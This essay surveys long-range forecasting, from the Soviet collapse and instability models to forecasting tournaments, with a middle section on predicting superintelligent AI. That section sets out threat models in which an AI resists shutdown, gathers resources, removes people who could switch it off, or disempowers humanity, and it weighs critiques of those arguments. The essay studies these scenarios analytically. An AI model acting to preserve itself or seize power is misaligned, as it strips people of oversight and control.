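Historians who consider how the Soviet collapse might have gone differently most often change one trigger, Mikhail Gorbachev. He became Soviet leader in 1985, and he relaxed censorship, allowed contested elections and declined to use the army to keep Eastern Europe communist. In *Armageddon Averted* (2001), Stephen Kotkin argued that the Soviet Union of 1985 was stagnant but stable and could have lasted much longer without those reforms. The communist governments of China, Vietnam, Cuba and North Korea did not open up their politics in this way, and China's government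 ended mass protests in 1989 by shooting protesters. All four governments outlasted the Soviet one by decades.

Another trigger was the failed coup of August 1991, which came the day before several republics were due to sign a treaty for a looser union. If the coup had not happened, a smaller union without the Baltic states might have survived, at least for a time.

The forecast "fifteen independent states by the end of 1991" therefore fails the test. "The Soviet Union will not be able to match NATO indefinitely" passes fairly easily, because it follows from a nearly fourfold gap in output that no Soviet leader was likely to close. Collins's forecast of a breakup falls between these two. The gap made some retreat likely, but a state can retreat by giving up distant allies and cutting its army, as Britain did after 1945 without losing Scotland or Wales.

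### Why revolutions take people by surprise

In *Sparks and prairie fires*, the economist Timur Kuran (1989) explains why a government can look secure until shortly before it falls. He observes that people who dislike their government tend to hide their views while the opposition looks weak. A small event that makes the opposition look slightly larger may persuade a few of them to speak up, which persuades others, until support for the government collapses.

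An example that the sociologist Mark Granovetter published in 1978 shows how small the event can be. In it, each of a hundred people will join a protest once enough others have joined. One needs nobody else, the next needs one other person, the next needs two, and so on up to 99. The first person starts, the second follows, and soon all hundred are protesting. But if the second person needs two others instead of one, nobody joins the first, so a small difference in one person can decide whether a revolution happens.

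The outcome in this crowd depends heavily on one person's courage, but in a different crowd it might not. Suppose two people will protest without anyone else, two need one companion, two need two, and so on up to two who need 49. The protest then grows from 2 to 6, 14, 30, 62 and finally 100, and it still reaches 99 if any one person refuses to take part. A revolution in this second crowd passes the test. But an outsider can't tell which kind of crowd they are looking at, because people keep their thresholds to themselves and may not know them until they have to decide whether to join.

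Kuran's argument therefore seriously undermines timing forecasts and also weakens the case for outcome forecasts. If discontent keeps growing, the thresholds fall and a revolution becomes likely sooner or later. But a widely disliked government can last for generations if nothing sets off the first few protesters. The theory gives us no way to tell which will happen, and little reason to expect a visible warning.

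It does explain why revolutions seem inevitable afterwards. Once the government has fallen, people feel free to admit that they hated it, and those who supported it have a reason to say the same. Historians then find plenty of evidence of discontent that nobody could have collected earlier. A few months after the Berlin Wall fell, the Allensbach Institute, a German polling organisation, asked East Germans whether, a year earlier, they had expected such a peaceful revolution. 5% said yes, 18% said they had expected it but not so fast, and 76% said it had surprised them completely.

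### Forecasting instability from four variables

If a country's condition matters more than the trigger, a model that leaves out triggers should still predict which countries are in danger. Goldstone, Bates and colleagues tested this for a CIA-funded research group in *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (2010). They counted 141 episodes of instability between 1955 and 2003, including civil wars, collapses of democracy, state failures and mass killings. For 117 of these, they had data from two years before the start, and they compared the country in each case with three stable countries from the same region and year.

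Only four variables were needed:

| Condition | Odds of instability two years later |
|---|---|
| Partial democracy with hostile factions | 37 times those of a full autocracy |
| At least four neighbours in armed conflict | 22 times those of other countries |
| High infant mortality (75th percentile against 25th) | 7 times as high |
| State discrimination against a minority | 2 times as high |

With these, the model correctly classified about 80% of the countries that became unstable and 82% of those that did not. Adding measures of inequality, ethnic diversity and oil exports did not improve its predictions. When Goldstone and colleagues used the model to predict instability four years in advance, accuracy fell only to about 75%, as one would expect if instability depended mostly on conditions that change slowly.

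Goldstone and colleagues then simulated real forecasts for 1995 to 2004. For each year they fitted the model only to earlier data and flagged the riskiest fifth of the world's countries. The model flagged 18 of the 21 onsets of instability in those years, but it also gave 233 warnings that were not followed by instability two years later. Flagged countries were therefore much more likely to become unstable in the target year than unflagged ones (about 7% compared with 0.3%), but most predictions of a crisis in a flagged country would still have been wrong.

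The model does better over longer periods. Goldstone and colleagues estimate that almost half of the countries that enter the highest tenth of risk become unstable within five years, and nearly 70% within ten. An analyst can forecast with some confidence that such a country will become unstable within a decade, but can't say in which year or in what way.

The simulation was less independent than it looks, because the team had chosen the four variables using data that ran to 2003. In *The Future is a Moving Target*, Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues (2019) found that the model's accuracy peaked in exactly the years the simulation covered and was relatively poor afterwards. The Arab uprisings, which began in late 2010 and struck autocracies that the model rated as fairly safe, account for only part of the decline. Bowlsby and colleagues conclude that the causes of instability change over time.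 A forecaster who relies on a country's underlying conditions has to assume that the same ones will still be dangerous decades later, but in this case which conditions were dangerous seems to have changed within about ten years.

The model puts repressive one-party states, such as the Soviet Union in 1985, in the category with the lowest risk. On this evidence, Gorbachev's reforms moved the country from a safe category towards a dangerous one, which supports the view that the collapse depended on the decision to reform.

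### Turchin's forecast for 2020

In 2010 Peter Turchin, a scientist who looks for mathematical patterns in history, forecast growing instability in the United States and Western Europe over the following decade. He based the American forecast partly on a cycle. Time reports that he had found turmoil in the United States about every fifty years between 1870 and 1970, which would put the next peak around 2020. He also used a model that combines social pressures into an index of political stress. When wages stagnate, people become easier to mobilise. When there are more ambitious graduates than positions of power, some of them turn against the system and lead the discontented. A government deep in debt has less money to buy off or control either group.

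In *The 2010 structural-demographic forecast for the 2010–2020 decade*, Turchin and Korotayev (2020) compared the forecast with counts of events in the United States, the United Kingdom and several other Western European countries, and found that anti-government demonstrations and riots had risen dramatically in all of them. According to Turchin (2020), they began the review in January 2020, before the pandemic lockdowns and the protests over the police killing of George Floyd. In January 2021, a crowd stormed the US Capitol to stop Congress from confirming the result of the 2020 presidential election.

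This is a real success for a dated forecast published ten years ahead. But Turchin was judging his own work, and "instability" covers everything from more demonstrations to civil war. Three peaks are also very few to infer a cycle from, and there was no comparable peak around 1820. The simultaneous rise in so many countries fits Turchin's theory only if the same pressures had built up in each. The 2008 financial crisis and the spread of social media are simpler explanations, and they would have produced a similar rise.

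Richard Cincotta, a demographer who had worked with the US National Intelligence Council, tried a more specific ten-year forecast. From 2007 he used countries' age structures to forecast which would gain or lose a high level of democracy by 2020, on the theory that democracy lasts better where fewer people are young. Cincotta (2021) reports that the forecasts did surprisingly well but expected too much liberalisation. He had forecast that new democracies were likely on North Africa's Mediterranean coast, and Tunisia became one after its revolution in 2011. Tunisia had therefore reached the forecast outcome by 2020, but that outcome was reversible, and its president suspended parliament three weeks before Cincotta published the review.

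### Popper and future knowledge

In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), the philosopher Karl Popper argued that nobody can predict the course of history. He reasoned that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history, and that nobody can predict scientifically what people will discover, because anyone who could state a future discovery in detail would already have made it. He concluded that this makes history unpredictable so far as it depends on such discoveries.

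Popper himself made that last qualification, and it leaves considerable room for forecasting. He accepted that economists, for example, can predict what will happen under stated conditions. A forecast can also be sound if no likely discovery would change the outcome. Someone who predicts that a currency peg will break if the government keeps printing money doesn't need to know what physicists will discover.

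Even an outcome that depends on a discovery may not depend on who makes it. The German chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered nuclear fission in December 1938 by bombarding uranium with neutrons. Irène Joliot-Curie and Pavle Savić were doing very similar experiments in Paris and would probably have found it soon if the Germans had not, so by 1938 the discovery was fairly path-insensitive. But nobody could have forecast it in 1930, because the neutron was still unknown.

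Popper's argument is strongest against forecasts that rest on a lack of alternatives. Collins made one in the 2013 book *Does Capitalism Have a Future?* He argued that automation will eventually leave half or more of the workforce without jobs and that capitalism will then collapse. He considered five ways people might find other work and judged each inadequate. Tsirel replies that the list leaves out work that requires personal contact, such as medical care, whose share of the American economy rose from 5% to 17.5% in fifty years. An argument like Collins's works only if its list of alternatives is complete, including those that people haven't invented yet. His successful forecast about the Soviet Union lends this one little support, since the two come from different theories.

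### Hindsight and forgotten failures

People overestimate how predictable an event was once they know it happened. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff had people read about a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814 and estimate the chances of four possible endings. Readers who didn't know the ending put the chance of a British victory at about one in three. Those he had told that the British won put it at more than one in two, although he had asked them to answer as if they didn't know. In a related study, people who had made predictions about President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union later remembered giving higher probabilities than they actually had to the events they believed had occurred.

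The obvious remedy is to keep written records of forecasts. The historian John Lewis Gaddis republished one of his as *How the Cold War Might End* (1992), subtitled "An Exercise in Faulty Prediction". He advises historians to keep track of how their predictions turn out, and complains that economists and political scientists too often fail to do so.

But a record of one forecast isn't enough, because people choose which forecasts to remember. Suppose forty scholars each predict the fall of some major state, and each has a 5% chance of being right by luck. The chance that at least one will be right is 87%. People will read the books that were right, and few will look up the forecasts that failed.

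Theories much like Collins's have produced different forecasts. In *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers* (1987), the historian Paul Kennedy also argued that empires decline when their military commitments outgrow their economies, but he did not think the Soviet Union was close to collapse. In 1991, the year the Soviet Union collapsed, George Friedman and Meredith LeBard used geopolitical reasoning to forecast a war between the United States and Japan within about a generation, which has not happened. For much of the twentieth century, both Western and Marxist scholars regarded the assimilation of ethnic minorities as inevitable, but nationalism later helped break up both the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia.

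A fairer test of Collins's principles would apply them to every large state in 1980, without regard to what happened later, and count how many of the states predicted to break up did so. Goldstone and colleagues tested their own model this way and found 233 false alarms.

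## Predicting the winner but not the moves: contests with a stronger player

Someone playing against a chess program can expect to lose without knowing how, because the program looks for a new way to win after every move. Yudkowsky and Soares make this point about the program Stockfish 17 in *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, a page on their book's companion website. They can't predict its moves, since anyone who could would play as well as it does, but they can easily predict that it will win. They expect the same of AIs that act in the wider world. As such an AI gets smarter, they argue, its actions become harder to predict, but it becomes easier to predict that it will reach whatever goal it has.

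### Knowing the goal instead of the moves

Yudkowsky calls this state of mind Vingean uncertainty, after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge. When Vinge tried to write about an intelligence greater than our own, the magazine editor John Campbell rejected the story, writing "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, argues that we can still know something about smarter beings, because we become less sure of their exact actions but more sure of the results.

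You can expect a strong chess engine to win without being able to predict its moves, even though the moves determine the result. Suppose the engine has 40 turns, and on each turn two moves look equally good to you but only one is good. You reasonably give each a 50% chance of being played, because you can't tell which one is good. If the engine chose by tossing a coin, it would find the good move on all 40 turns about once in a trillion games. But you know that the engine can tell which move is good, and it finds that move nearly every time.

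Arbital makes the same point with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Imagine a second program that picks moves at random, using your own probabilities for what Deep Blue would play. Your forecast of the next move is the same for both programs. But if Deep Blue makes a move you thought unlikely, there is probably a reason for it that you missed, and your chances of winning are worse than you believed, whereas the same move from the random program is probably a blunder.

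In an older essay, *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky describes a friend driving him to the airport through an unfamiliar city. He can't predict any of the turns, but he is confident that they will reach the airport. To be confident, he has to know that his friend wants him to catch the flight, can plan a route and knows the city well enough, but he doesn't need to know where the journey starts.

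A comment on *Seq Rerun Belief in Intelligence*, a later discussion of the essay, objects that this isn't special to intelligence, since anyone can predict that about half of many coin tosses will be heads, even though nobody can predict a single toss. But if someone forces the first ten tosses to land heads, the later tosses don't make up for it, whereas a driver who meets a closed road takes another one. The driver's arrival is therefore path-insensitive as long as some road remains open and the driver still wants to get there.

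Arbital notes that greater intelligence may not help in a game so simple that people already know the best play. Two careful children will always draw at noughts and crosses, and a computer could do no better against either of them.

### What a chess rating predicts

Chess players measure differences in strength with Elo ratings, named after the physicist Arpad Elo. If one player's rating is d points higher than the other's, the stronger player's expected score per game is

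E = 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. A lead of 400 points gives 1/(1 + 0.1), or 0.91, and a lead of 800 gives 1/(1 + 0.01), or 0.99. An expected score is not quite a chance of winning. A player could average 0.91 with 91 wins and 9 losses in a hundred games, or with 82 wins and 18 draws.

These ratings summarise past results. After each game, both players' ratings change in proportion to the difference between the actual score and the expected one. With a typical multiplier of 20, a favourite with a 400-point lead gains about 2 points for a win and loses about 18 for a defeat. Ratings that predict badly therefore change until they predict better. They work because people have played many thousands of games under the same rules. Nobody could have calculated them from a general idea of how intelligent each player is.

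*Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* gives Stockfish a rating of 3700, against a human record of 2882. Under the Elo formula, Stockfish's expected score against a human at that record rating would be 0.99 per game. This estimate is less reliable than one comparing two people, because engines get their ratings mostly by playing other engines. The essay also argues that Stockfish wins even though it doesn't understand every position better than every human. Finding a position that an engine misjudges therefore doesn't show that people can beat it.

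A chess player rated 800 points above an opponent has an expected score of 0.99, and so should still lose about one game in a hundred if none are drawn. ChessBase's *The 1858-Rated Kid Who Beat a Super-GM* (2026) describes how Pakornnarong Liukasemsarn, a young Thai player rated 1858, beat the grandmaster Andrey Esipenko, who was rated roughly 800 points higher and missed several chances to attack.

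### Starting without a piece

In chess, a stronger player can make a game fairer by giving odds, or starting without a piece. Leela Chess Zero, an engine built by volunteers, has versions trained to play this way, which had played more than a million games by December 2025. Grandmaster Matthew Sadler has written about an early match in 2024, in which David Navara beat Leela at knight odds. The later results come from Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who runs the programs on his home computers. His *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (2025) describes three matches against Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's strongest players.

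| Leela starts without | Opponent | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A knight | Navara, 2024 | Navara won 7–3 |
| A knight | Nakamura, blitz, 2025 | Leela won 14–2 |
| A rook | Nakamura, blitz, 2025 | Leela won 9.5–4.5 |
| A rook | 17 players in Jerusalem, slow games, November 2025 | Leela won 22–9 |
| A queen (opponent without a knight) | Jeffery Xiong, blitz, March 2026 | Xiong won 20–14 |
| A queen | Nakamura, bullet (faster than blitz), 2025 | Drawn |

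Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) describes how the chess engine Leela, playing without one of its rooks, scored 71% against opponents with an average rating of 2166. For decades, chess players had assumed that a master with an extra rook would beat any computer in a slow game. The Jerusalem players had ninety minutes each, while Leela played at blitz speed, with up to a dozen games running on one computer. By the Elo formula, its score corresponds to a rating of 2321, which is master level. Leela would have scored close to 100% in even games, so the missing rook made a large difference, but it still won most of the points.

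Thinking time mattered about as much as material. In blitz games at rook odds against players from the world's top 50, Leela's results corresponded to a rating of 2909, nearly 600 points higher than in Jerusalem. Kaufman estimates that in slow games a player needs a rating of about 2400 to score evenly against Leela at rook odds, and about 2600 at knight odds. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes the queen-for-knight contest, which was open to strong players and played with a few minutes per game. Only Xiong had a winning score, and Kaufman expects Leela's results to get noticeably worse with each extra minute.

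Training for odds games also helps Leela. Kaufman says a side that is behind should avoid even exchanges, because being down 9 to 8 is better than being down 5 to 4. Leela keeps pieces on the board and the position complicated until its opponent makes a mistake. In Jerusalem, no player who started a rook ahead beat it with an accuracy below 97%, as measured by Stockfish.

So even though an engine is far better than any human, a forecaster can't predict the winner without knowing what each side starts with and how long it has to think. In a conflict with an AI, people would start with a very large material advantage: the factories, the power stations and the armies. But the AI might think much faster, and people would then be like a chess player with minutes on the clock facing an opponent with hours. In chess, people can measure how much skill makes up for a missing rook by playing more games,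 but nobody has comparable results for a conflict between people and an AI.

### Similar means for different goals

Stockfish's programmers gave it the goal of winning at chess. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in an essay on predicting the behaviour of AI, object that we don't know a trained AI's goal in advance. In their example, engineers train a robot to find a red square in a maze, and it seems to have learned to solve mazes. Once outside with red paint, it starts painting the ground, because it had learned to prefer red floors. Identifying such a system's goal already requires predicting what it will do, so a forecast that starts from the goal assumes much of what it is supposed to predict.

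Instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals would seek many of the same means, is an attempt to get round this problem. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, credits the idea mainly to Steve Omohundro in 2008 and the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2012. Bostrom argued that some things would help to achieve "a wide range of final goals" in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. *Institutional AI* (2026) lists five: self-preservation, keeping one's present goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources. Even an AI whose only aim was to calculate digits of π could use more computers, and would have a reason to remove anyone who might switch it off.

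The computer scientist Stuart Russell argued that a robot has a reason to preserve itself because "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead". However, *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee needs to survive only until it has done so. Goals with a much wider scope would give an AI reasons to gather resources for years.

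Some researchers have tried to prove that most goals favour staying switched on. Suppose an AI can either shut down, which leads to one outcome, or keep running and choose among nine others. If it ranks the ten outcomes at random, shutdown has a one in ten chance of coming top. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved in 2021 that, more generally, a choice that leaves more options open than another is the better one under most ways of assigning rewards to outcomes.

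Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, replies that the result depends on how one counts outcomes. Suppose the single shutdown state were replaced with a huge network of harmless states, such as counting sheep in different ways, and agents could not leave the network. By the same theorem, most agents would enter it. If that conclusion is right, engineers have an easy way to make AI safe. But if it is wrong because a sensible agent would see that the sheep-counting states are much alike, then the number of states is also little evidence of whether an AI would resist shutdown.

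Thorstad mainly objects that something can be useful to an agent without the agent pursuing it. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. To cause a catastrophe, an AI would have to want power enough to permanently disempower humanity for it. Thorstad also gave the language model GPT-4o an example of Russell's, in which an AI with the goal of quickly curing cancer gives everyone tumours to test drugs on. GPT-4o refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This shows that it understood what was wrong with the plan, whereas older examples of badly specified goals assumed an AI would not. The refusal is weaker evidence about how a more capable system would act on its own, since an agent can understand a moral reason without being moved by it.

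Tarsney defends part of the thesis. In his model, an agent has more power when it can bring about a wider range of outcomes, and an agent with random goals is more likely to choose the position with more power if the two positions can be ranked, but often they can't be. For example, suppose there are ten possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any one of them and leave the other nine equally likely. In another, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to 25%, leaving the rest at about 8% each. An agent that would be happy with every outcome but one should take the first position, where it is certain to be satisfied. An agent that wants only one of the ten should take the second, where its chance is 25% instead of 11%. Predicting the choice therefore requires knowing something about what the agent wants.

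This problem is smaller if an AI has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, because the ability to bring about almost any outcome is useful for almost any goal. In a world of many strong rivals, where seeking power is risky and takes a lot of resources, Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence may not be very informative. He also does not argue that the goals of real AIs will resemble random ones. Developers choose how an AI is trained and may succeed in giving it goals that don't lead it to seek power. Even so, he says a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent seeks power would be more than enough to worry about.

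### Objections to the two-player picture

Critics of the chess comparison also question whether an AI would have a lasting goal, as a chess player does. A program that answers a question and then stops has none, whereas Stockfish tries to win throughout the game. Tarsney replies that people will probably choose to build AIs that pursue goals over long periods, because such systems can replace human workers. An AI with a goal also has a reason to keep it, since a future version with a different goal would work towards something else. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) notes, however, that an agent might change its own goals so that it always honours contracts, because others would then be more willing to deal with it.

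Chess is zero-sum (one side's gain is the other's loss), so the players have nothing to bargain over. Much of life is different. Tarsney imagines a group of friends ordering a pizza. They all like the same toppings, and they would all defer to anyone in the group who suggested something else, so each of them has complete power over the pizza and nobody loses by it. But when agents want incompatible things and won't defer to each other, gaining power at least partly means taking it from others.

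How much an AI would gain from a fight depends on what it could get without one. Suppose it can have 60% of some resource by agreement, or fight for all of it and get nothing if it loses. If it cares only about the expected amount, it should fight whenever its chance of winning is above 60%. But if the fight would destroy half the resource, even certain victory would bring it only 50%, and it should accept the agreement. A much stronger AI might expect to win with little loss, so bargaining protects people least when the gap in strength is largest. An agreement made today would also have to hold after the AI had become stronger.

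A contest may have more than two sides. In an old puzzle, three people take turns shooting at each other in a random order. They hit their target 100%, 80% and 50% of the time. The two better shots aim at each other first, and the worst shot does best by firing into the air until one of the others is dead. The worst shot then survives 52% of the time, the best 30% and the second-best 18%. People might likewise do well among several AIs that were each other's main threat. But the puzzle assumes that the two weaker shots can seriously hurt the strongest. If one AI were far ahead of the rest, or if the AIs made a deal among themselves, the contest would be more like chess against a stronger player.

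Unlike chess, the world also contains luck and hidden information. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* discusses the objection that an unpredictable environment limits how much can be gained from more intelligence. If a coin toss decided 30% of games, a player who won all the others would win 85% overall, but would win the majority of nine such games more than 99% of the time. Luck therefore helps the weaker side mainly when the contest is short or when one defeat finishes the stronger side. The stronger side can also benefit when a contest is open-ended. An AI in the world could look for moves that nobody had thought to forbid, whereas Stockfish has to obey the rules of chess.

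Finally, nothing defines winning between people and AI the way the rules define it in chess. An AI that became the world's richest investor would have won something, but could have done so without anyone dying. Yudkowsky and Soares's chess argument supports only the forecast that a sufficiently capable AI will get what it wants. Whether this would be a catastrophe depends on the wider case about what AIs will want. Tarsney describes three ways it could be: the loss of human control might itself be the disaster, the AI's final goal might be incompatible with human life, or the AI might kill or enslave people to stop them from threatening its power. An AI whose only goal was to win chess tournaments could do so without any of these, as chess engines already do.

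## How accurate long-range forecasts have been

Long-range forecasters have far fewer past results to learn from than chess players, who can estimate a stronger player's chances of winning from millions of finished games. Someone who makes 25-year forecasts may see the results of only one set of them during a career.

### Why old forecasts are hard to grade

In 2019 Muehlhauser looked for studies that had graded large collections of forecasts made at least ten years ahead, and commissioned a new study. He concluded that it is difficult to learn much of value from these collections.

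Many of the forecasts are vague, and even precise ones can be hard to check. A 1980 forecast said that 400 cities would have passed a million inhabitants by 2000. The researchers Muehlhauser had commissioned found two sources on city populations, but neither gave figures for 2000, and the count also depends on where city boundaries are drawn. A 1977 forecast that American cars would average 27 to 29 miles per gallon in 2000 was right if it meant new cars, which averaged about 28.5, but wrong if it meant all cars on the road, which averaged about 22.

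Few of the forecasters said how confident they were, which makes their accuracy hard to judge. If half of someone's predictions come true, that is a good result if they gave each one a 50% chance, but a bad one if they gave each 90%. Muehlhauser could seldom compare the forecasts with a simple method, such as extending a trend. The forecasters also had little reason to be careful, because as far as he could tell, even the organisers of the best-known exercises never checked the results. Forecasters weren't randomly assigned to methods, so when one method did better than another, the difference might have come from the people or the questions.

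Forecasting tournaments avoid most of these problems, but their forecasts are usually short-range. Most questions in the Good Judgment Project, where Tetlock first identified superforecasters, were about events one to six months away. An older project of Tetlock's had included some 25-year questions, but when Muehlhauser wrote, most were not due to resolve until 2022.

### Nuclear weapons and borders, 25 years on

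In *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) graded forecasts that 13 people made in 1988 and 34 people made in 1997. Both groups estimated the chance that each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, would declare itself a nuclear power and carry out a test explosion within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about whether a border would move or a region would secede.

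Tetlock chose these subjects because they change slowly, which gave the forecasters a reasonable chance. Of the countries on the lists, India and Pakistan became declared nuclear powers in 1998 and North Korea did in 2006. Nine of the 40 border questions ended in a change.

About a third of the forecasters specialized in nuclear proliferation, and nine of the 1997 group specialized in border disputes or secession. The table gives their Brier scores, in the version that counts only one of the two possible outcomes. A perfect score is zero, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25.

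| | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nuclear weapons** | | | |
| Specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Other forecasters | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Always predicting no change | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Always giving the true base rate | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| **Borders and secession** | | | |
| Specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Other forecasters | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Always predicting no change | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.23 |
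| Always giving the true base rate | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

The specialists were clearly better at forecasting the spread of nuclear weapons. In their 25-year forecasts, they gave an average chance of 72% to the countries that went on to test a weapon and 9% to those that did not, while the other forecasters gave 52% and 13%. Specialist knowledge made no difference to forecasts about borders, and Tetlock and colleagues suggest this is because the engineering needed to build a bomb is much better understood than the politics that changes borders. One forecaster in 1997 singled out South Asia and North Korea, where nationalism seemed stronger than sanctions, and thought that Israel and the United States would make building a bomb difficult in the Middle East.

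Errors grew with the time horizon in both subjects, partly because more happens in 25 years than in five. Compared with always predicting no change, the border forecasters had 40% less error at five years and 35% less at 25. Compared with predicting the true base rate, which nobody could have known in advance, they had about a third less error at five years and about an eighth less at 25. So they kept some skill over 25 years, but most of it may have come from knowing roughly how often borders move.

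The evidence for the specialists' skill on nuclear weapons is weaker than the number of forecasts suggests, because it depends on three countries, and Pakistan tested in response to India's tests a few weeks earlier. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that they posed easy questions in a calm period. They also fit a curve to the scores to project them further ahead. On that curve, border forecasts would become no better than answering 50% every time shortly after fifty years, while the nuclear specialists would still do better than that after a hundred. This projection is little more than a guess because the curve is fitted to only three time horizons.

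The 1997 group also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. The specialists' average was 5% within ten years and 40% within a hundred, both of which imply a risk of about 0.5% a year. The other forecasters gave 13% and 42%, which imply about 1.4% a year over the first decade but 0.5% a year over the century. Some of them probably didn't raise their estimates enough for the longer period, a common mistake with risks that accumulate over time.

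The specialists have the better score so far because there has been no nuclear war. They had thought one less likely than the other group did, so if one had begun before 2007, they would have had the worse score (0.85 against 0.73). Both groups gave almost the same probability for the whole century, so knowing which has been more accurate doesn't help estimate that risk.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

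Between June and October 2022, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts took part in a tournament on threats to humanity, including AI, nuclear war and pandemics. Tetlock and others at the Forecasting Research Institute designed it to find out whether people who disagreed could persuade one another. Participants made their own forecasts, then discussed them in teams over several stages and wrote down their reasons. The organisers gave prizes for good explanations.

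Hadshar, in an account written with the institute, reports that the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, counting fewer than 5,000 survivors as extinction. The median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For AI killing more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the medians were 12% among AI experts and 2.13% among superforecasters.

The superforecasters and experts disagreed about more than whether advanced AI would arrive. In a survey after the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that AI able to replace human labour cheaply would exist by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median estimate of the probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%. With this assumption, the experts' median was still six times the superforecasters', down from about nine times.

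### Scoring people on each other's forecasts

The organisers couldn't wait until 2100 to see who was right, so for questions beyond 2030 they used reciprocal scoring, described in the opening section. Each participant gave their own forecast and also predicted those of the other experts and superforecasters.

In *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021), Karger, Monrad and colleagues tested the method on questions whose answers later became known. They randomly assigned some forecasters to reciprocal scoring and scored others on what happened. The two groups were equally accurate, and both did better than a control group. This is good evidence that reciprocal scoring makes people try to be accurate. However, it could fail on a question about 2100 if forecasters all expected each other to repeat a well-known figure.

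In the tournament, people who were better at predicting others' forecasts tended to give lower estimates of risk. According to Hadshar, the top fifth of AI experts on this measure, only five people, gave a median of 0.24% for extinction from AI by 2100, compared with 3% for all the AI experts. Superforecasters also did better than experts overall, but only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, while both groups predicted the experts about equally well. Superforecasters are a small community who often discuss forecasts, so they may have done well because they already knew each other's opinions.

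### The answers that have come in

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's review found that experts and superforecasters had almost identical accuracy overall, and that both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. But the typical participant did no better than two simple rules, assuming no change and extending the current trend. The median of many participants' forecasts was considerably more accurate, but it still did not beat extending the trend.

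The biggest misses concerned AI. In July 2025, AI systems performed at gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best secondary-school students. Superforecasters had given this outcome a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. On three tests of language models' knowledge and reasoning, superforecasters gave the results that occurred chances of between 7% and 20%, and experts gave them between 21% and 44%. These four errors are not fully independent, since anyone who expected slow progress on one test would have expected it on the others.

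Both groups underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, against median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines removed about 10,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, where superforecasters had expected 320,000 and experts 600,000. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, so their forecasts were more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology.

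The organisers found almost no correlation between people's short-run accuracy and their long-run estimates. They had hoped to use short-run accuracy to judge whose long-run estimates to trust. With only 38 questions, luck explains much of the difference between people's scores, so they could have missed a real but modest correlation. More questions will resolve in 2030, but even a clear correlation then would suggest, not prove, that the better forecasters were also right about 2100.

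### Eight weeks of argument

The groups may have differed because participants had not spent enough time on AI or had misunderstood each other. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues tested this in April and May 2023 with 22 people who strongly disagreed about AI risk (*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*). The eleven sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts. The eleven concerned participants were all experts, recommended by staff at the foundation that paid for the study and by others in the effective altruism movement, which encourages people to work on such risks. The study shows what people on each side believe, but not how common either view is.

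Over eight weeks, the typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical concerned participant spent 31. They read background material, argued online and on video calls, and learned to summarise each other's arguments well. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Much of this small change had causes outside the project. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to pay attention to the risk after OpenAI released GPT-4.

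Rosenberg and colleagues also asked participants to find questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether independent testers would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For a typical pair of opponents, learning the answer would on average narrow a gap of 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. The sceptics put little trust in theoretical arguments with many steps but said that demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would change their views. The concerned group cared more about progress in making AI pursue the goals its developers intend.

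The groups were much closer when they considered a longer period and a wider range of harms. Each participant estimated the chance that, within a thousand years, AI would cause extinction, halve the population or leave people with very low well-being. The sceptics' median was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%. Both groups also thought it about 90% likely that AI would exceed human performance in most economically relevant fields by 2100. But Rosenberg and colleagues also asked when AI would replace humans as the main force deciding what happens in the world, and the concerned group's median answer was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

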